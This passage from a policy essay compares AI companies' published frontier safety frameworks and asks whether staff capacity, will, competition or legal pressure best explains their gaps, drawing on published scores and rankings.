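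Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. It published this promise in the same month that Anthropic dropped its own. Microsoft would lose less by pausing than Anthropic would, because it could keep selling OpenAI's models while its own were on hold. Microsoft has internal experts who are independent of the model's developers decide when to bring in outside testers, which is a sensible use of the company's size.

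Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) provides some evidence that the company has people to carry out its framework. It describes an incident response programme and work on evaluations with government institutes in the US and elsewhere. Detailed results for a particular model, like those from Amazon, would be better evidence.

Nvidia's framework is strongest on everyday management. Stelling and colleagues gave it 75% for risk culture, because Nvidia plans to interview its engineers about early warning signs and hold regular safety drills. It calculates risk as

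risk = likelihood × severity × observability

but doesn't seem to apply the formula to specific scenarios of harm. This looks like ordinary engineering practice that Nvidia extended to AI. None of the three studies checked whether the drills take place.

A lack of capacity explains Meta's gaps less well than those of the other three companies. Meta scored highest on risk modelling, at 41%, partly for describing how a model might break into a fully patched corporate network without human help. Someone there clearly understands the subject. But Meta's strictest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" such an attack, so it could cease to apply if a competitor's model were equally dangerous. Meta also scored lowest of the four on governance, at 15%.

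Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's rankings between December 2025 and summer 2026, and its score rose from 1.10 to 1.32. The reviewers credited its fuller framework and additional testing, but criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A shortage of staff can't explain this, because enforcing such an agreement takes more legal work than dropping it.

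### Staff, will and distance from the frontier

One way to separate the explanations is to ask what resources each missing item would have required. A small company may skip a laboratory trial because it can't run one, but a rich company that doesn't name the person who can stop a release must have another reason.

Lack of staff explains the gaps best at Magic. It probably also explains why so few companies write about elicitation. But it does not explain why xAI removed its two numerical limits or why OpenAI published no risk tiers. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's reports also show that a company with many specialists can still have gaps.

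Lack of will may explain the gaps that capacity does not, but this argument easily becomes circular. A critic sees that a company did little, concludes that it did not care, and then uses this to explain why it did little. What a company gives up is better evidence of its will. Moonshot weakened a model it was about to release, and OpenAI left its most important training idle for eleven days. Leaders' statements, such as the sceptical ones by Mistral's chief executive, also help a little. xAI's change from "will" to "may" in a passage it took from the EU code may show reluctance, but a cautious lawyer could have made the same edit for a company that fully intended to comply.

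Distance from the frontier explains some of the differences in what companies test. Cohere and Naver had less reason than OpenAI to worry that their models could attack well-defended systems without human help. Distance is also consistent with the top of the Future of Life Institute's ranking, where the three originators come first. It doesn't explain xAI's result well, since Stelling and colleagues counted xAI among the frontier five and still gave it 16%. Amazon is an exception in the other direction, because it was already testing for catastrophic risks in late 2025 when, according to *Amazon Steps Forward*, its Nova 2 Pro Preview scored 62 on an index of general ability that Google's best model led with 73.

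Companies behind the frontier may even find it easier to write a good framework. Companies outside the frontier five had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, or that these companies promise more because they face less pressure to carry out their promises. G42's annual external audit and Microsoft's pause pledge could fit either interpretation, and neither company has yet had to hold back a world-leading model.

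### Competition and legal pressure

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune (2025) that companies lacked safety plans because of competition and a lack of regulation. This is plausible for the industry as a whole, but competition alone can't explain why Anthropic scores four times as high as Cohere, because every company in the comparison has competitors.

Competition better explains changes over time. Anthropic gave it as a main reason for dropping its pause pledge, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their commitments. All four companies have grown, so none seems to have become less able to do the work. Competition may also hurt some companies more than others. Amazon and Microsoft sell other companies' models through their clouds, so they depend less on their own next model than Anthropic or Magic does.

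The law has mostly influenced what companies write about. Microsoft now screens any model covered by the EU's AI Act or the laws of California or New York, and Chinese developers test mainly for what their own government requires. But a legal minimum leaves companies a great deal of room to differ. Anthropic and xAI are both covered by California's law, yet they are at opposite ends of the Future of Life Institute's rankings of American companies.

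Internal capacity seems to limit what a company can do, but not to determine how much of that it does. Limited capacity is the best explanation for the gaps at Magic, and one of several at Cohere and Naver. At xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, the more obvious gaps are in things they have the resources to do, so priorities, competition and legal caution probably matter more. This judgement is based on about a dozen companies and mostly on their own publications, so new disclosures could change it. If xAI disclosed that it employed only three evaluators, for example, a staff shortage would become a much better explanation for its missing tests, but not for its missing thresholds.

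### Marking the four expectations

Research on organisations suggested that late adopters would write vaguer frameworks. The scores by Stelling and colleagues support this when originators are compared with adopters, since the three originators average 29% and the nine adopters 16%. But the pattern reverses among the adopters. Magic and Naver, which published in 2024 before the rush to meet the Paris deadline, scored 11% and 10%, while the seven that published around the deadline average 17%. Size and outside help seem to matter more than the publication date.

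The level of detail is also mixed. Naver scored 90% for how precisely it scheduled its tests, and G42 named the members of its risk committee, while Google DeepMind removed the names of its councils. Numerical thresholds are rare, with eight of the twelve companies scoring 10% or less on them. An adopter could therefore copy an originator faithfully and still produce a vague framework.

The evidence partly supports the expectation that practice lags most where work is costly and hard to observe, but nobody has tested it properly. Wang and colleagues found the least evidence on weight security, while every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. But the study counted disclosures rather than practice, and some cheap, visible work was missing too. Companies averaged 34% on rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. A proper test would compare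 audits of hidden and visible work at the same companies.

Legal pressure seems to make frameworks more alike, so the third expectation has clearer support than the others. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft all wrote about manipulation and loss of control after the EU published its code, and xAI copied whole lists from it. Naver followed South Korea's AI law instead, and its framework became less like the others. But these are selected examples. Nobody seems to have measured how similar all twelve texts were before and after the laws, and the companies could have added some of the new subjects because their models had changed.

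There is some evidence that adopting a policy builds capacity, at least sometimes. Amazon is the best example. It published its framework for the Paris summit and has since reported on at least two models, paid for a large human study and changed its safeguards because of the result. xAI began publishing system cards on the day it released its first complete framework, and Meta now does more testing than before.

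No one has tested whether the policies caused the growth. Amazon already had security engineers and plenty of money, so it fits Nash and Howard's finding about firms with existing programmes. It might have run the same tests without a framework, because its business customers care about safety. It also bought its largest study from a contractor, and Krishna and colleagues do not say whether Amazon's own team has grown. Magic started with almost nobody to do this work, and there is still no public sign that its promise produced a working set of evaluations.
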